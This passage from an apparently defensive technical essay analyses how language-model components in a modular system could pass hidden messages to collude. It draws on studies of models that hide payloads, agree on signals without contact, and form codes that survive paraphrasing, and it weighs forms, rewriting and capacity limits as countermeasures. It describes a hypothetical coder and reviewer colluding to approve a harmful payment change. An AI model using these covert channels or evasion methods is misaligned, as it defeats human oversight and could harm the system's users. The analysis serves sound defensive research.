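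Hiding a payload was much easier when the model already had it. Karpov gave 34 models short sequences of numbers to hide in answers to questions such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. Many scored close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, hid four-digit sequences perfectly in 54% of trials and placed 92% of the individual numbers correctly. It hid sequences of eight one-digit numbers perfectly every time. The monitor, which received the question and the answer but no hint about the scheme, caught about 1% of that model's one-digit messages.

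Longer sequences were harder. Claude Opus 4.5 placed 79% of the numbers correctly when the sequence had eight digits, 29% with sixteen and 12% with fifty. A model that is bad at hiding long messages can therefore still be good at hiding short ones, and a harmful signal between a coder and a reviewer may be very short.

Karpov's results are weak evidence about what models could learn, because he relied on prompting alone. He says stronger evidence would require fine-tuning. He also switched off the models' private reasoning where possible. That makes sense for a test of written reasoning, but it may understate how well a component could hide a message after planning it in private. His tests also predate the strongest models in the study by Dineen and colleagues, in which copies of GPT-5.6 Sol developed a working code from feedback.

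### Agreeing without contact

In *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026), the models had to devise their own scheme, whereas *NEST* supplied one. A sender saw two words, learned which was the target and wrote a description of each. A separate copy of the same model read both descriptions and had to name the target. Both copies knew the rules of the game but had no supplied code, shared history or feedback.

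Each of the 300 word pairs appeared twice, once with each word as the target, and a pair counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. A receiver that always chose the same word from a pair would fail on that pair.

With no restrictions, five of the seven models scored above 90%, often because the sender openly labelled the target. The researchers then told the sender to hide its signal from a reader who didn't know about the game, and counted a pair as failed if a separate model spotted an explicit signal. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 91.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 64%. The other five scored between 4.7% and 38.7%. If the receiver's two guesses were independent, a score of 37% would mean each guess was right about 61% of the time, so the channel would be unreliable even for sending one bit.

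The inspecting model, GPT-4o-mini, was older and fairly weak, and it was asked to catch only what a casual reader would recognise. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether Gemini's signals would get past a serious monitor. It does suggest that two copies of a model can sometimes agree on a one-bit signal at the first attempt. A reviewer in a real system would have a harder task, because nobody would have told it to look for a signal.

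Model size did not reliably predict performance here either. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the smaller V4 Flash when there were no restrictions, but worse when the models had to conceal the signal. Models also coordinated less well with models from other families than with copies of themselves, which gives an operator another reason to use models from different developers.

### When the reader is the weak link

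Most of these tests score a transmission from end to end. The sender hides a message, the receiver tries to read it, and the researchers check whether the receiver's answer is right. A failure could mean that the message was never in the text or that the receiver missed it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*.

The experiment collected 7,200 responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 400 from each model under each of six supplied rules. One copy of a model had to hide a phrase of one to four words in its answer to an ordinary request, and another copy of the same model tried to read the phrase. Separately, a program that was given the phrase checked whether it could be reconstructed from the text.

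In 168 cases, about 7% of all failures, the program found the phrase although the receiver had failed. End-to-end scoring therefore did not grossly understate these senders' ability when the receiver was a copy of the sender. But the result depended heavily on which model was the receiver. Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 responses, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini read 157 correctly, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 1. A tester using Claude Haiku as the receiver could easily have concluded that the sender had hidden almost nothing.

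Both Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini read more messages after the researchers explained where and how to look. On another set of 72 responses by Gemini, Claude Haiku improved from 5 messages to 57, and GPT-5.4-mini from 16 to 30. Claude Haiku had missed most of the messages because it failed to find them, not because it was unable to read them.

The senders also hid the phrase in patterns that the instructions had not specified and the researchers had not anticipated. The revised program found 706 such responses, 675 of them from Gemini, and receivers had read 647 of the 706 correctly. The original program had missed them all, and by its count Gemini was the worst of the three at hiding messages, with 43% of its responses confirmed. After the researchers added the new patterns, Gemini was the best, with 71%.

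Tailor and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they noticed some of the patterns only after examining the responses. A match does not prove that the model chose the pattern deliberately, but chance is an unlikely explanation, since the same search for unrelated phrases in 1,500 of the responses found no matches. In another 946 cases, the receiver named the right phrase even though it was not openly stated and the program could not determine how the text encoded it. Checking for only one expected pattern can therefore understate a sender's ability as much as using a weak reader can.

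End-to-end scores can also overstate a model's ability to pass hidden messages. When the researchers changed one letter of a hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases. It was probably filling in what it expected, so some of its correct answers may have been partly guesses. A correct answer also does not show that the message was well hidden. A monitor rated one group of Gemini's responses as more suspicious than ordinary answers in about 98% of comparisons.

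In the billing system, testing the coder only with a weak reviewer could mislead the operator. If the pair fails to pass hidden messages, the operator may approve both. A later upgrade to the reviewer could then let it read the coder's signals, even though the coder has not changed. It would be safer to test each component separately, as a sender with the strongest available reader and as a reader with the strongest available sender.

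### Whether a lack of skill protects a system

Tailor and colleagues also ran a broader comparison that included three small open models. They collected 3,200 responses from each model under eight rules, and each model read its own messages. The table's last column excludes cases where the message appeared openly in the text.

| Model | Messages read correctly | Read correctly and not openly visible |
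|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.4% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4% | 1.2% |

The two Llama models nearly always failed, even though the researchers told them exactly which rule to use. This result is the best support for the threshold argument in any of these studies. A system built entirely from such models would have great difficulty passing a hidden phrase unless someone trained them to do better.

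Small size alone does not prevent a model from passing hidden messages. Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and did ten times as well. On one rule that carried only four bits, Qwen3-4B read 91% of its own messages correctly, although the checking program could confirm the hidden bits in only 39% of them. An operator would have to measure each model's abilities rather than infer them from its parameter count. The test would also have to use payloads as short as the shortest dangerous signal.

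A model that reads hidden messages poorly may still be able to send them. Under one of the rules, about a fifth of Llama 3.1 8B's responses contained the correct message, but the model could not read the message in any of the 82 responses that hid it properly. In a system with weak workers and a strong planner, like the one Żywot and colleagues built, a worker like this might be able to signal to the planner even though two workers could not signal to each other.

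A weak component might also carry a message it can't read. Suppose a strong planner writes instructions, a weak coder copies part of them into its report for context, and a strong reviewer reads the report. The reviewer then sees the planner's exact wording, and the coder only had to copy it. None of these studies tested such a relay, but this possibility means an operator can't treat a weak model between two strong ones as a barrier unless the weak model puts everything into its own words or reports through a form that leaves no room for copied text.

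Fine-tuning is a more serious problem for the threshold argument. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to carry a hidden channel, which also worked on requests and secrets that were not in the training data. The models' scores on six standard benchmarks fell by an average of only 0.8% to 6.4%, so ordinary capability tests might not reveal the change. One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always failed in the comparison by Tailor and colleagues. The two tasks differed, so the rates are not comparable, but the model's failure when prompted clearly did not show what it could learn through fine-tuning.

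These researchers installed the channel on purpose. Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues tried and failed to get a similar model to invent secret messages through reinforcement learning, which suggests that such channels do not arise readily by accident. Still, CycleGAN's two networks, which had no general abilities, learned a code when their joint training rewarded it. A threshold measured by prompting therefore protects a system only if the components' weights have not changed since the test, and if nobody had already trained a code into them that the test would not trigger. The first condition is hard to meet for narrow models because developers usually produce them by fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

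The threshold argument offers almost no reassurance when the components are frontier models in narrow roles. Telling a model to act as a code reviewer does not remove the skills that Gemini 3.1 Pro used to coordinate with a copy it had no prior contact with, or those that GPT-5.6 Sol used to pass on a confidential finding. Such models may, however, be reluctant to use these skills. Karpov had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 from his reasoning test because it refused to hide messages, and newer GPT-5 models hid numbers less often than GPT-4.1 partly because they refused more often.

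A refusal is useful, but it doesn't show that a model is unable to hide a message. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 declined to hide the numbers but then wrote an answer that contained part of the sequence. A refusal also depends on the model recognising the request. A direct request to hide a message is easy to recognise, but Sol developed its code without such a request.

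## How much a hidden channel can carry, and how much would be enough

When a coder and a reviewer can communicate through a hidden channel, the harm they can do with it depends on how much information it can carry. An operator who can't prevent the channel might still keep it too small to matter. To do that, the operator needs to estimate how much each message can carry and how much a harmful scheme needs to convey.

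### The limit on one message

A sender can hide information only in choices that its task leaves open. Let C be the content that the task fixes, such as the facts the coder has to report, and let M be the message it writes. The freedom left in the choice is the conditional entropy

H(M | C) = − Σ_c P(c) Σ_m P(m | c) · log₂ P(m | c)

This measures, in bits, how uncertain someone who already knew the content would be about the exact message. Now let S be a secret that has nothing to do with the content. The information that the message gives such a reader about S is

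I(S; M | C) = H(M | C) − H(M | C, S) ≤ H(M | C)

because the entropy being subtracted can't be negative. A reader who doesn't know the content learns no more than this. The average payload therefore can't exceed H(M | C), whatever code the components use and however capable they are.

If the coder has N acceptable wordings and uses them equally often, its choice among them can carry at most log₂ N bits. Two wordings allow one bit, and 1,024 allow ten. Uneven habits lower the limit for a sender that has to remain statistically undetectable, because it can use only the variety already present in its ordinary writing. A coder that ordinarily mentions the tests first in nine reports out of ten can hide at most 0.47 bits per report in that choice. To carry a full bit, it would have to mention them first only half the time, and a monitor could eventually detect that change.

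Research on hiding data in machine-written text uses the same limit. *STEAD* (2026) takes the average entropy of a model's choices per token as the theoretical maximum for hidden data. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) scores each method by the ratio of hidden bits delivered to information in the text, which can't exceed 1.

Wording is only part of this freedom, because few tasks fix all the content. A planner that splits a request into five independent tasks can list them in 120 different orders, which is worth up to 6.9 bits before it has chosen a single word. A coder can decide which minor problems to mention. If T is what the task really fixes, and the content can be read off the message, then

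H(M | T) = H(C | T) + H(M | C, T)

The first term is discretion over content and the second is discretion over wording. A paraphraser that preserves meaning can reduce only the second.

### A form and a report

Suppose the operator replaces the planner's written instructions with a form that has five fields, and the planner may choose any of four options for each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to complete the form, so each form carries at most 10 bits. This limit holds as long as software rejects any other entry, but it doesn't cover signals in the timing or number of forms.

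The operator can lower the limit by checking fields. If ordinary software can work out the correct values of three of the five fields, such as a file's programming language, the planner can freely choose only the other two, and the limit falls to 4 bits. The check removes no legitimate information because the coder still receives all five values.

Suppose the planner writes a 2.4 KB report, roughly 400 words, and a separate model paraphrases it. Roger and Greenblatt, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), estimated that about 3 bits of hidden information per KB survived paraphrasing. At that rate the report carries 7.2 bits, so sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 18 reports, compared with 13 of the unchecked forms.

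The 10 bits are a mathematical maximum, but the 3 bits per KB were measured with particular hiding schemes and models, and a better scheme could exceed that rate. Dineen and colleagues later found a rate that is probably higher. Some of the pairs they tested learned to communicate through a paraphraser at about 1.3 bits per update, which is more than 8 bits per KB if an update of 12 to 20 words takes about 150 bytes. However, the paraphraser sometimes changed the facts, which may have helped the pairs communicate.

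### Converting accuracy into bits

That figure of 1.3 bits comes from a conversion. In the monitored experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the secret was one of four equally likely options, so it was worth two bits. Suppose the receiver identifies it with probability p, and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong answers. Each guess then conveys

I = 2 − H(p) − (1 − p) · log₂ 3

where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). The H(p) term is the remaining doubt about whether the guess is right. The last term is the doubt about which of the other three answers is true if the guess is wrong. At 25% accuracy, which is chance, the result is zero.

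| Messages between copies of GPT-5.6 Sol | Accuracy | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered unaltered | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| Paraphrased only after the code had formed | 45% | 0.14 |
| Paraphrased from the first exchange, weakest of three games | 75% | 0.8 |
| Paraphrased from the first exchange, other two games | 87.5% | 1.3 |

In the second row, accuracy fell by a little more than half, but the information fell by 93%, so paraphrasing disrupted the established code more than the accuracy suggests. The remaining information could still matter if a sender has only one fact to convey and can repeat it. At 0.14 bits per message, the sender would need at least 15 messages to convey two bits reliably. The senders in the experiment couldn't do this because the secret changed every round.

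These estimates are cautious because they assume that errors are spread evenly, which gives the lowest information consistent with any accuracy above chance. If a receiver always mistook the third connection for the fourth, someone who knew this could learn more from its guesses. Averaging across games can also understate how much information some channels carry. Claude Opus 5's average accuracy of 36.9% converts to only 0.05 bits, although a channel had formed in three of its ten games. An operator should therefore convert the accuracy of each pair of components separately.

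None of these figures measures the capacity of the updates themselves. The experiment used only four possible secrets, so it couldn't have measured more than two bits per message even if the wording could carry far more.

### How much a scheme needs

The table below compares the sizes of several payloads with how much the form and the paraphrased report can carry. The last row assumes a 300-word plan, or 1,800 characters, at one bit per character, a rough figure for well-compressed English.

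| What the receiver has to learn | Bits | Forms (10 bits) | Paraphrased reports (7.2 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to let a change through | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of 16 known plans to follow | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Which line of a 5,000-line program to alter | 12.3 | 2 | 2 |
| A 128-bit key | 128 | 13 | 18 |
| A new plan | about 1,800 | 180 | 250 |

The size of the payload depends on the information the receiver already has, K, because the sender has to supply only the remaining H(plan | K) bits. Four bits can select one of 16 ways to divert a payment if the coder already has all 16, but a coder with no information about payments needs the whole explanation.

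Narrow models have a real advantage here, because the 10-bit form that is more than large enough for two general models is far too small to teach a narrow coder a new scheme. But the size of the advantage depends on the link. The planner has to tell a narrow coder what to write, which takes many bits, while the coder only has to tell the reviewer to let the change through. If training had already given the reviewer a habit of approving such changes on a signal, one bit would be enough, and the reviewer wouldn't need to understand the scheme. So reducing capacity helps most between the planner and the coder. Between the coder and the reviewer, the operator needs some other protection, such as requiring a person to confirm any new payment account.

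The operator also has to count what the components know from sources other than the hidden channel. Two components may have been trained on the same public list of software flaws, or may share a project document that describes the billing program in detail. A short reference to either could replace a long explanation.

Average capacity can mislead when the harmful message is short. Suppose the coder uses an unusual clause order in only one report in a thousand, to signal the reviewer to let one harmful change through. The entropy of that choice is about 0.011 bits per report. An average limit of 0.1 bits per report would permit it, even though one signal is enough to get the harmful change approved. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang made a related criticism of computer security practice. They argued that capacity alone can't measure how vulnerable a system is, and proposed a "small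 message criterion" to supplement it.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* separates systems that a small, fixed amount of leaked information can compromise from those that only a sustained leak at a high enough rate can compromise. An encryption key or an approval signal is small enough to compromise a system of the first kind. A database of customers' payment histories is of the second kind, because a thief needs a lot of the data.

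### Adding up small payloads

Small payloads add up if the receiver can keep them or look them up later. If the planner sends the coder 100 paraphrased reports a day at 7.2 bits each, they carry 720 bits in total, enough for five 128-bit keys. But if the coder starts afresh with each report and can't look up old ones, it can't combine the pieces, so the planner has to fit the whole payload into one report.

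Establishing the code also takes information. Singling out one of the 24 possible codes in the four-sentence games takes log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits. The receiver got at most one bit of feedback per round, so it needed at least five rounds to be certain of an arbitrary code. With 64 sentences and 64 values, each message could carry six bits, but singling out one of the 64! possible codes takes about 296 bits. This helps explain why the receiver in the 64-sentence test had learned almost nothing after 24 rounds.

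Free text offers far more possible messages than that. Dineen and colleagues calculated that with a trillion possible messages, a simple learner that couldn't apply what it learned about one message to any other would still be at chance, 25% accuracy, after 24 rounds. The models did better than this with free wording, and Dineen and colleagues suggest that this is because the senders used only a small fraction of the possible messages.

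Two components that have to learn a code from feedback will probably use much less than H(M | C). Components don't have to learn a code this way if they already share one or can guess one, as copies of Sol did with the weather sentences. An operator who can't rule out that the components learned a code in training should plan for the full theoretical limit. If there is good evidence that they start without a code, the operator can expect payloads of only a few bits for a long time.

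### Limits on covert channels in computer security

Computer security reached a similar position decades ago. In 1985, the US Department of Defense adopted the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria as its standard for rating computers that handled classified information. The higher ratings required developers to look for covert channels and estimate how fast each one could transmit. A channel above 100 bits per second seemed too fast for a secure system, since many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. A channel below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system was also supposed to be able to record the use of any channel above 0.1 bits per second.

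The criteria allowed slow channels because removing them could make a system less efficient or break existing software. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) gives the example of programs that signal to each other by using up shared memory. Giving each program a fixed portion of memory closes the channel but leaves memory idle whenever a program isn't using all of its share. Other channels came from features that existing software relied on.

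Slowing a channel often hurt performance less than closing it. If a system numbered new processes in sequence, one program could signal to another by choosing whether to start a process, which would change the next number. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, but assigning the numbers at random reduced that to almost nothing, with a negligible effect on performance. Making the clocks that programs could read less precise slowed one system by only 5–6%.

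The guide acknowledges that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and uses two examples to show why the right limit depends on what the system protects. The first system holds 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. The guide considers a channel of 10,000 bits per second tolerable there, because it could leak only 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and a later audit would probably reveal such long use. The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate it tolerates in the first system.

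An operator of a modular system can use the same method by deciding what would do harm, working out how many bits that takes, and setting the limit below that number. The guide's warning about combining channels applies too, because two components may be able to use several small channels at once. The operator therefore has to add up the capacities of the form, the timing and any shared files.

However, the numerical thresholds don't transfer to language models. A planner that sent one paraphrased report a minute would have a hidden channel of 0.12 bits per second, well below the rate that the 1985 criteria accepted in most settings, but a single report could still carry a signal to begin. Bits per message or per job is a more useful measure for language models, because a component can do harm with one message, no matter how rarely it sends them.

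The rules also had a different purpose. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* defines covert channels as flaws in systems that separate users by security clearance, where the danger is that someone receives data above their clearance. In the billing example, all the components may be entitled to see the same files. The danger there is that they coordinate, and the information they pass may be a decision one of them has just made rather than a secret file that could be guarded.

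Engineers could also calculate the maximum rate of many older channels by listing the operations a program could perform and timing them. For one channel based on a full file table, the guide gives 47.63 bits per second. Nobody can list every acceptable way to write a code review, so for free text the operator has to rely on estimates of H(M | C) or on tests of particular codes. The operator can use the older method only where a form replaces the free text.

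### What fixed formats cost

The drawback of forms is that they can make the components worse at their work. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured this effect in ten models that had to answer in one of four formats, including JSON, a common way of writing data in named fields. When asked for a format but not forced to follow it, all six open-weight models did worse on mathematics, science and logic problems than when they answered freely, by an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points depending on the model. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing on average under the same conditions.

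Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format. Software that blocked invalid output usually caused a smaller further loss, though it badly reduced one commercial model's accuracy in formats other than JSON. When the models answered freely first and then put the answer into the format, they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found much larger losses on harder problems, and argues that the loss depends on how much ability a model has to spare. (The title's "capacity" means this spare ability, not channel capacity.) On difficult competition mathematics, a detailed JSON format had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. When Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the loss. Even Claude Opus 4.7's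 score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

Haiku lost no accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues, which seems to contradict Fan's result. A likely reason is that Fan's format required the model to set out its approach and verify each step in separate fields, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers that ran out of space. Space doesn't explain all of the losses, though, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish every answer. In Fan's tests too, reasoning first and formatting later restored most of the lost accuracy, about 80% in Haiku's case.

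These results are somewhat awkward for systems of narrow models, because small open models are the obvious candidates for narrow components and seem to lose the most performance when they must follow a format. Fine-tuning a component on its own form might reduce the loss, but neither study tested that. The remedy of reasoning first is easy to apply in a modular system, because the coder can work in free text and send the reviewer only the completed form. The coder's notes add nothing to the channel as long as the reviewer never sees them, and the monitor can still read them for signs of planning.

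However, neither study measured the kind of form that limits a payload to 10 bits. A JSON message can contain whole paragraphs inside its fields, which leaves the sender almost as much freedom as an ordinary report. To set a firm limit, the operator has to replace free text with fixed options, and the legitimate message then has to fit within the same limit. With 10 bits, the coder can tell a reviewer which of several familiar problems it met, but it can't describe a problem that nobody foresaw when designing the form.

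One compromise is to use the form for routine reports and let the coder write freely only to a person, who decides what to pass on. Unusual problems can then still be reported, but reviewing them takes the person's time, and anything the person forwards word for word reopens the channel. The amount of work depends on how often the form is inadequate. An operator could measure this by running the form alongside ordinary reports for a few weeks before relying on it.

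## Whether rewriting messages closes the channel

An operator who can't replace free text with a form can have a separate model paraphrase each message before delivery. In the billing system, the coder would send its report to this model, and the reviewer would receive only the paraphrase. The monitor could still read the original. The paraphrasing achieves nothing if the original also reaches the reviewer by another route, such as a shared project folder.

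Suppose the coder writes "All tests pass, and the change is ready for review", and the paraphraser delivers "The update has passed every test and is ready for someone to check." The rewrite removes a code that depended on the word "change", but not one that depended on clause order, because the tests still come first. The operator can remove that one too by telling the paraphraser always to put test results last.

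Payloads carried by the choice of content are harder to remove. If the coder finds six minor problems and has room to mention two, it can choose among 15 pairs. That choice can carry up to 3.9 bits, and a faithful paraphraser has to pass on whichever pair it receives. Emphasis is a borderline case. The paraphraser might turn both "a risk" and "a serious risk" into "a risk". This removes a possible signal, but if the coder meant the difference, the reviewer loses a useful warning.

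Even an ideal paraphraser, which ignored the wording completely, would leave the sender free to choose the content. Real paraphrasers leave more room for a covert channel because the sender's wording influences theirs.

### The 3-bit estimate

The estimate of 3 bits per KB comes from *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a model could learn to use a hidden reasoning step. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's, which it had to infer from a short biography. Models that answered immediately matched the user 54% of the time, compared with 80% for models trained on 2,000 examples of a supplied code that hid the inference in the answer's opening sentence. Random opening sentences gave no benefit, and in two of the six training runs the model failed to learn the code properly.

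Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing separately, on several hiding schemes they built by hand rather than on this model's code. The schemes used programs that could call language models as often as they needed, and the sender and receiver both knew the scheme in advance. This deliberately made hiding messages easier, since a model would have to devise and run such a scheme unaided. One program hid a random string of bits in an answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, and another program tried to recover the string. The questions were 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics problems.

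The experiments used two forms of paraphrasing. In the simpler form, the paraphraser saw only the answer and was told to keep its meaning. In the context-aware form, it also saw the question and was told to keep only what was relevant to answering it, so it could drop irrelevant remarks that the simpler form would keep.

To estimate capacity, they measured how often the receiver recovered the string perfectly and converted that share into bits, as with the earlier four-way secret. Paraphrasing nearly always cut capacity below 2 bits per answer, or roughly 3 bits per KB. Only the schemes that most damaged answer quality transmitted more than 1 bit. The Llama 2 model's answers to the general instructions had an average entropy of 783 bits, so the theoretical capacity before paraphrasing was hundreds of times larger.

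Roger and Greenblatt also point out that long messages can sometimes get past a paraphraser that catches most of them. If the paraphraser and the receiver each notice an n-bit payload with probability q, and do so independently, the capacity is about

n · q · (1 − q)

With n = 30 and q = 0.9, the paraphraser catches nine out of ten payloads, but the channel still carries 2.7 bits per answer.

For this reason they added a check that penalised answers that looked odd. The 3-bit estimate therefore applies only to the schemes they built, and only when context-aware paraphrasing is combined with such a check. One scheme adapted to the check still got an average of 2 bits per answer through without incurring the penalty. They excluded attacks aimed at the paraphraser, and warned that advanced models might find strategies that people would not.

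### Codes that form around a paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the paraphraser "plays second", meaning that a developer would freeze the sender's weights before training the paraphraser, so the sender could not adapt to it. Later work has weakened this assumption. The Sol models' weights were also frozen, but the models could learn from their histories. Dineen and colleagues found that rewriting disrupted an established code far more than one that had formed under rewriting from the first exchange.

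In *Hidden in Plain Text*, first released in 2024 and published in 2025, Mathew and colleagues studied codes that arise under optimisation. According to Dineen and colleagues, Mathew's team produced collusion in two ways. They either trained the models' weights or kept the weights frozen and had separate learner models read batches of labelled examples and rewrite the acting models' instructions. The collusion emerged as a means to an end, and hiding strategies could survive paraphrasing when the optimisation worked against the paraphrasing. The Sol pairs had no such outside learner, so these experiments are closer to the situation of a developer who trains or tunes components together.

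The earlier formula for the coder and the reviewer helps to explain why optimisation has this effect. Their average score was 1/2 + 2sr, where s is the strength of the coder's signal and r is the strength of the reviewer's response. Suppose a paraphraser preserves the signal with probability k and otherwise replaces it with a random choice. The score becomes

1/2 + 2ksr

Suppose clause order survives with k = 0.1. If the pair already has a perfect code based on clause order, adding the paraphraser lowers their score from 1 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. The operator might then conclude that the defence works.

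Now suppose the pair trains with the paraphraser in place, and the coder's choice of which minor problem to mention survives with k = 0.9. From the same starting point, the training pressure to signal through that choice is nine times as strong as the pressure to signal through clause order, and the pair can reach a score of 0.95. Although the paraphraser nearly destroyed the old code, training with it leads the pair to a new code that uses the content of the message instead of its wording.

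A developer therefore has a difficult choice about when to introduce rewriting. Components that have never encountered rewritten messages may work badly with them, but components trained on a shared score with the paraphraser running can learn to use whatever signals survive it. A developer might avoid both problems by training each component on examples of rewritten text, without rewarding the group for its joint result. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* provides some evidence that this could work, since training Claude 3.7 Sonnet on paraphrased versions of its written reasoning did not reduce its performance. That experiment concerned one model's reasoning, though, and paraphrasing messages between components may hurt performance more.

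### What rewriting costs

In the 2023 tests, the loss of quality from paraphrasing depended on the task. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given mathematics problems and paraphrased GPT-4's solutions to them, the solutions kept almost all of their advantage in quality over its own. On general instructions, paraphrasing reduced by 8% how often a judge preferred the answers to a reference. The tests involved rewriting single answers, whereas the components of a modular system have to build on one another's rewritten messages.

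In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) report a much greater downside in ChatDev, a system in which language-model agents with roles such as programmer and reviewer develop software together. Under each condition, the agents attempted each of five small programs ten times.

| Condition | Full passes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
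| No rewriting | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Context-free paraphrasing | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Context-aware paraphrasing | 3 | 14 | 33 |

If the runs were independent, chance probably doesn't explain the fall from 15 passes to 4, but the difference between 4 and 3 is too small to be meaningful. The results also varied a lot by program. A painting program accounted for 7 of the 15 original passes, none of the 4, and one of the 3. Across the other four programs, full passes fell from 8 out of 40 to 4 under one kind of rewriting and 2 under the other. All ten attempts at a poker game failed under each kind of rewriting, compared with three failures without it.

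Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that simple paraphrasing doesn't offer an acceptable trade-off between security and performance in realistic settings, and report that some covert channels persisted despite it. Five small programs are a narrow basis for such a general conclusion. Even without rewriting, the system fully succeeded in fewer than a third of attempts, and it used models that are now at least a year old. Stronger models might recover better from a vague or altered instruction.

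The damage is still plausible, because software depends on exact names. If a paraphraser changes "invoice_total" to "the total on the invoice", the meaning is the same, but the next component may write code that no longer fits the program. The operator could exempt names and code from rewriting, but the sender could then hide a payload in the exempted text.

Rewriting also takes time and money. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost and about 50% to the delay, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. The prices are out of date, but delay is likely to remain a particular problem for modular systems, where each component may have to wait for the rewritten message before it can start.

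### Fidelity against disruption

The reviewer needs to distinguish between reports that call for different responses. If the paraphraser preserves all of those distinctions, the coder can signal by choosing which report to send. Removing some of the distinctions blocks the signals that rely on them, but it also removes the legitimate information they carry.

Roger and Greenblatt divide the failures into two kinds. Sometimes a paraphraser understands the text but can't produce a good alternative. For instance, it may flag an unusual example as possibly carrying a payload but fail to find another that makes the same point. In other cases it doesn't understand the text well enough to identify what it can safely change. For example, it may need to understand a whole program to determine whether it can swap two function calls.

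Rewriting can only partly protect the billing system, because the reviewer has to inspect the coder's actual code. That code could still carry hidden messages even if the report were perfectly paraphrased. Software can standardise the code's layout, and Roger and Greenblatt suggest coding standards that reduce the number of optional choices, but a programmer can usually solve a problem in many correct ways.

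The operator can sometimes escape the dilemma by adding information. In the example of the six minor problems, an ordinary code-checking program might find all six and attach them to the report in a fixed order. The reviewer would then learn more, and the coder would no longer choose which two to report. This works only for facts that something other than the coder can establish, so it wouldn't help with the coder's opinion that a design is fragile.

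Another approach is to train the paraphraser to reduce the advantage that a shared code gives the receiver while preserving the receiver's performance. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) consider this in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

Because rewriting lowers performance so much in some settings, the operator may want to use it only between the planner and a narrow coder, where limiting the channel's capacity helps most. Rewriting the coder's reports to the reviewer also lowers performance but gives much less protection, because a single covert bit that survives the rewriting can be enough there.

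### Whether the operator must trust the paraphraser

A paraphraser reads every message on a link and writes everything the receiver sees, so it could leave out a warning that a change affects payment routing or add a signal of its own. Roger and Greenblatt recommend using a model too weak to read and preserve hidden information, which is why they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite GPT-4's answers. They believe a weaker model can often paraphrase without much loss of quality, because rewriting an answer is easier than producing one.

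Dineen and colleagues instead used a copy of Sol to rewrite messages between two other copies, so their results don't show how a weaker paraphraser would have performed. It might have disrupted the code more but also made more mistakes. Even Sol found it hard to rewrite messages accurately. Of its 160 rewrites of established messages, they judged that only 28 both started from an accurate original and preserved its facts. The receiver had identified all 28 findings from the originals but identified only 12 from the rewrites, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Faithful rewriting therefore disrupted most of the code, but the sample is too small to determine how much remained.

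A weak paraphraser, like any weak model between two strong ones, can relay a payload by copying a phrase. The operator can guard against this with ordinary software that rejects any rewrite sharing long runs of words with the original, apart from approved names. The monitor can check for missing warnings by comparing the two versions, which is much easier than searching one version for a hidden code. The paraphraser doesn't need memory or information about whether the job succeeded, so the operator can reset it after every message, which denies it the kind of experience the Sol pairs used to develop their code.

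These precautions reduce how much we need to trust the paraphraser, but they don't solve a problem that Roger and Greenblatt expect. If frontier models pull far ahead of the best model that can't use steganography, a paraphraser weak enough to trust might be too weak to understand what it rewrites. The problem would be worst for a frontier planner, whose messages may contain subtle reasoning. A weak paraphraser should be able to understand a narrow coder's routine reports for longer.

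### Narrow tasks

Narrow tasks ease the dilemma when the receiver needs only a few distinctions and the operator can list them in advance, because the paraphraser can then discard everything else. Results were better on mathematics than on general instructions, which is mild evidence for this, since a mathematical solution consists mostly of a few steps that a paraphraser can restate.

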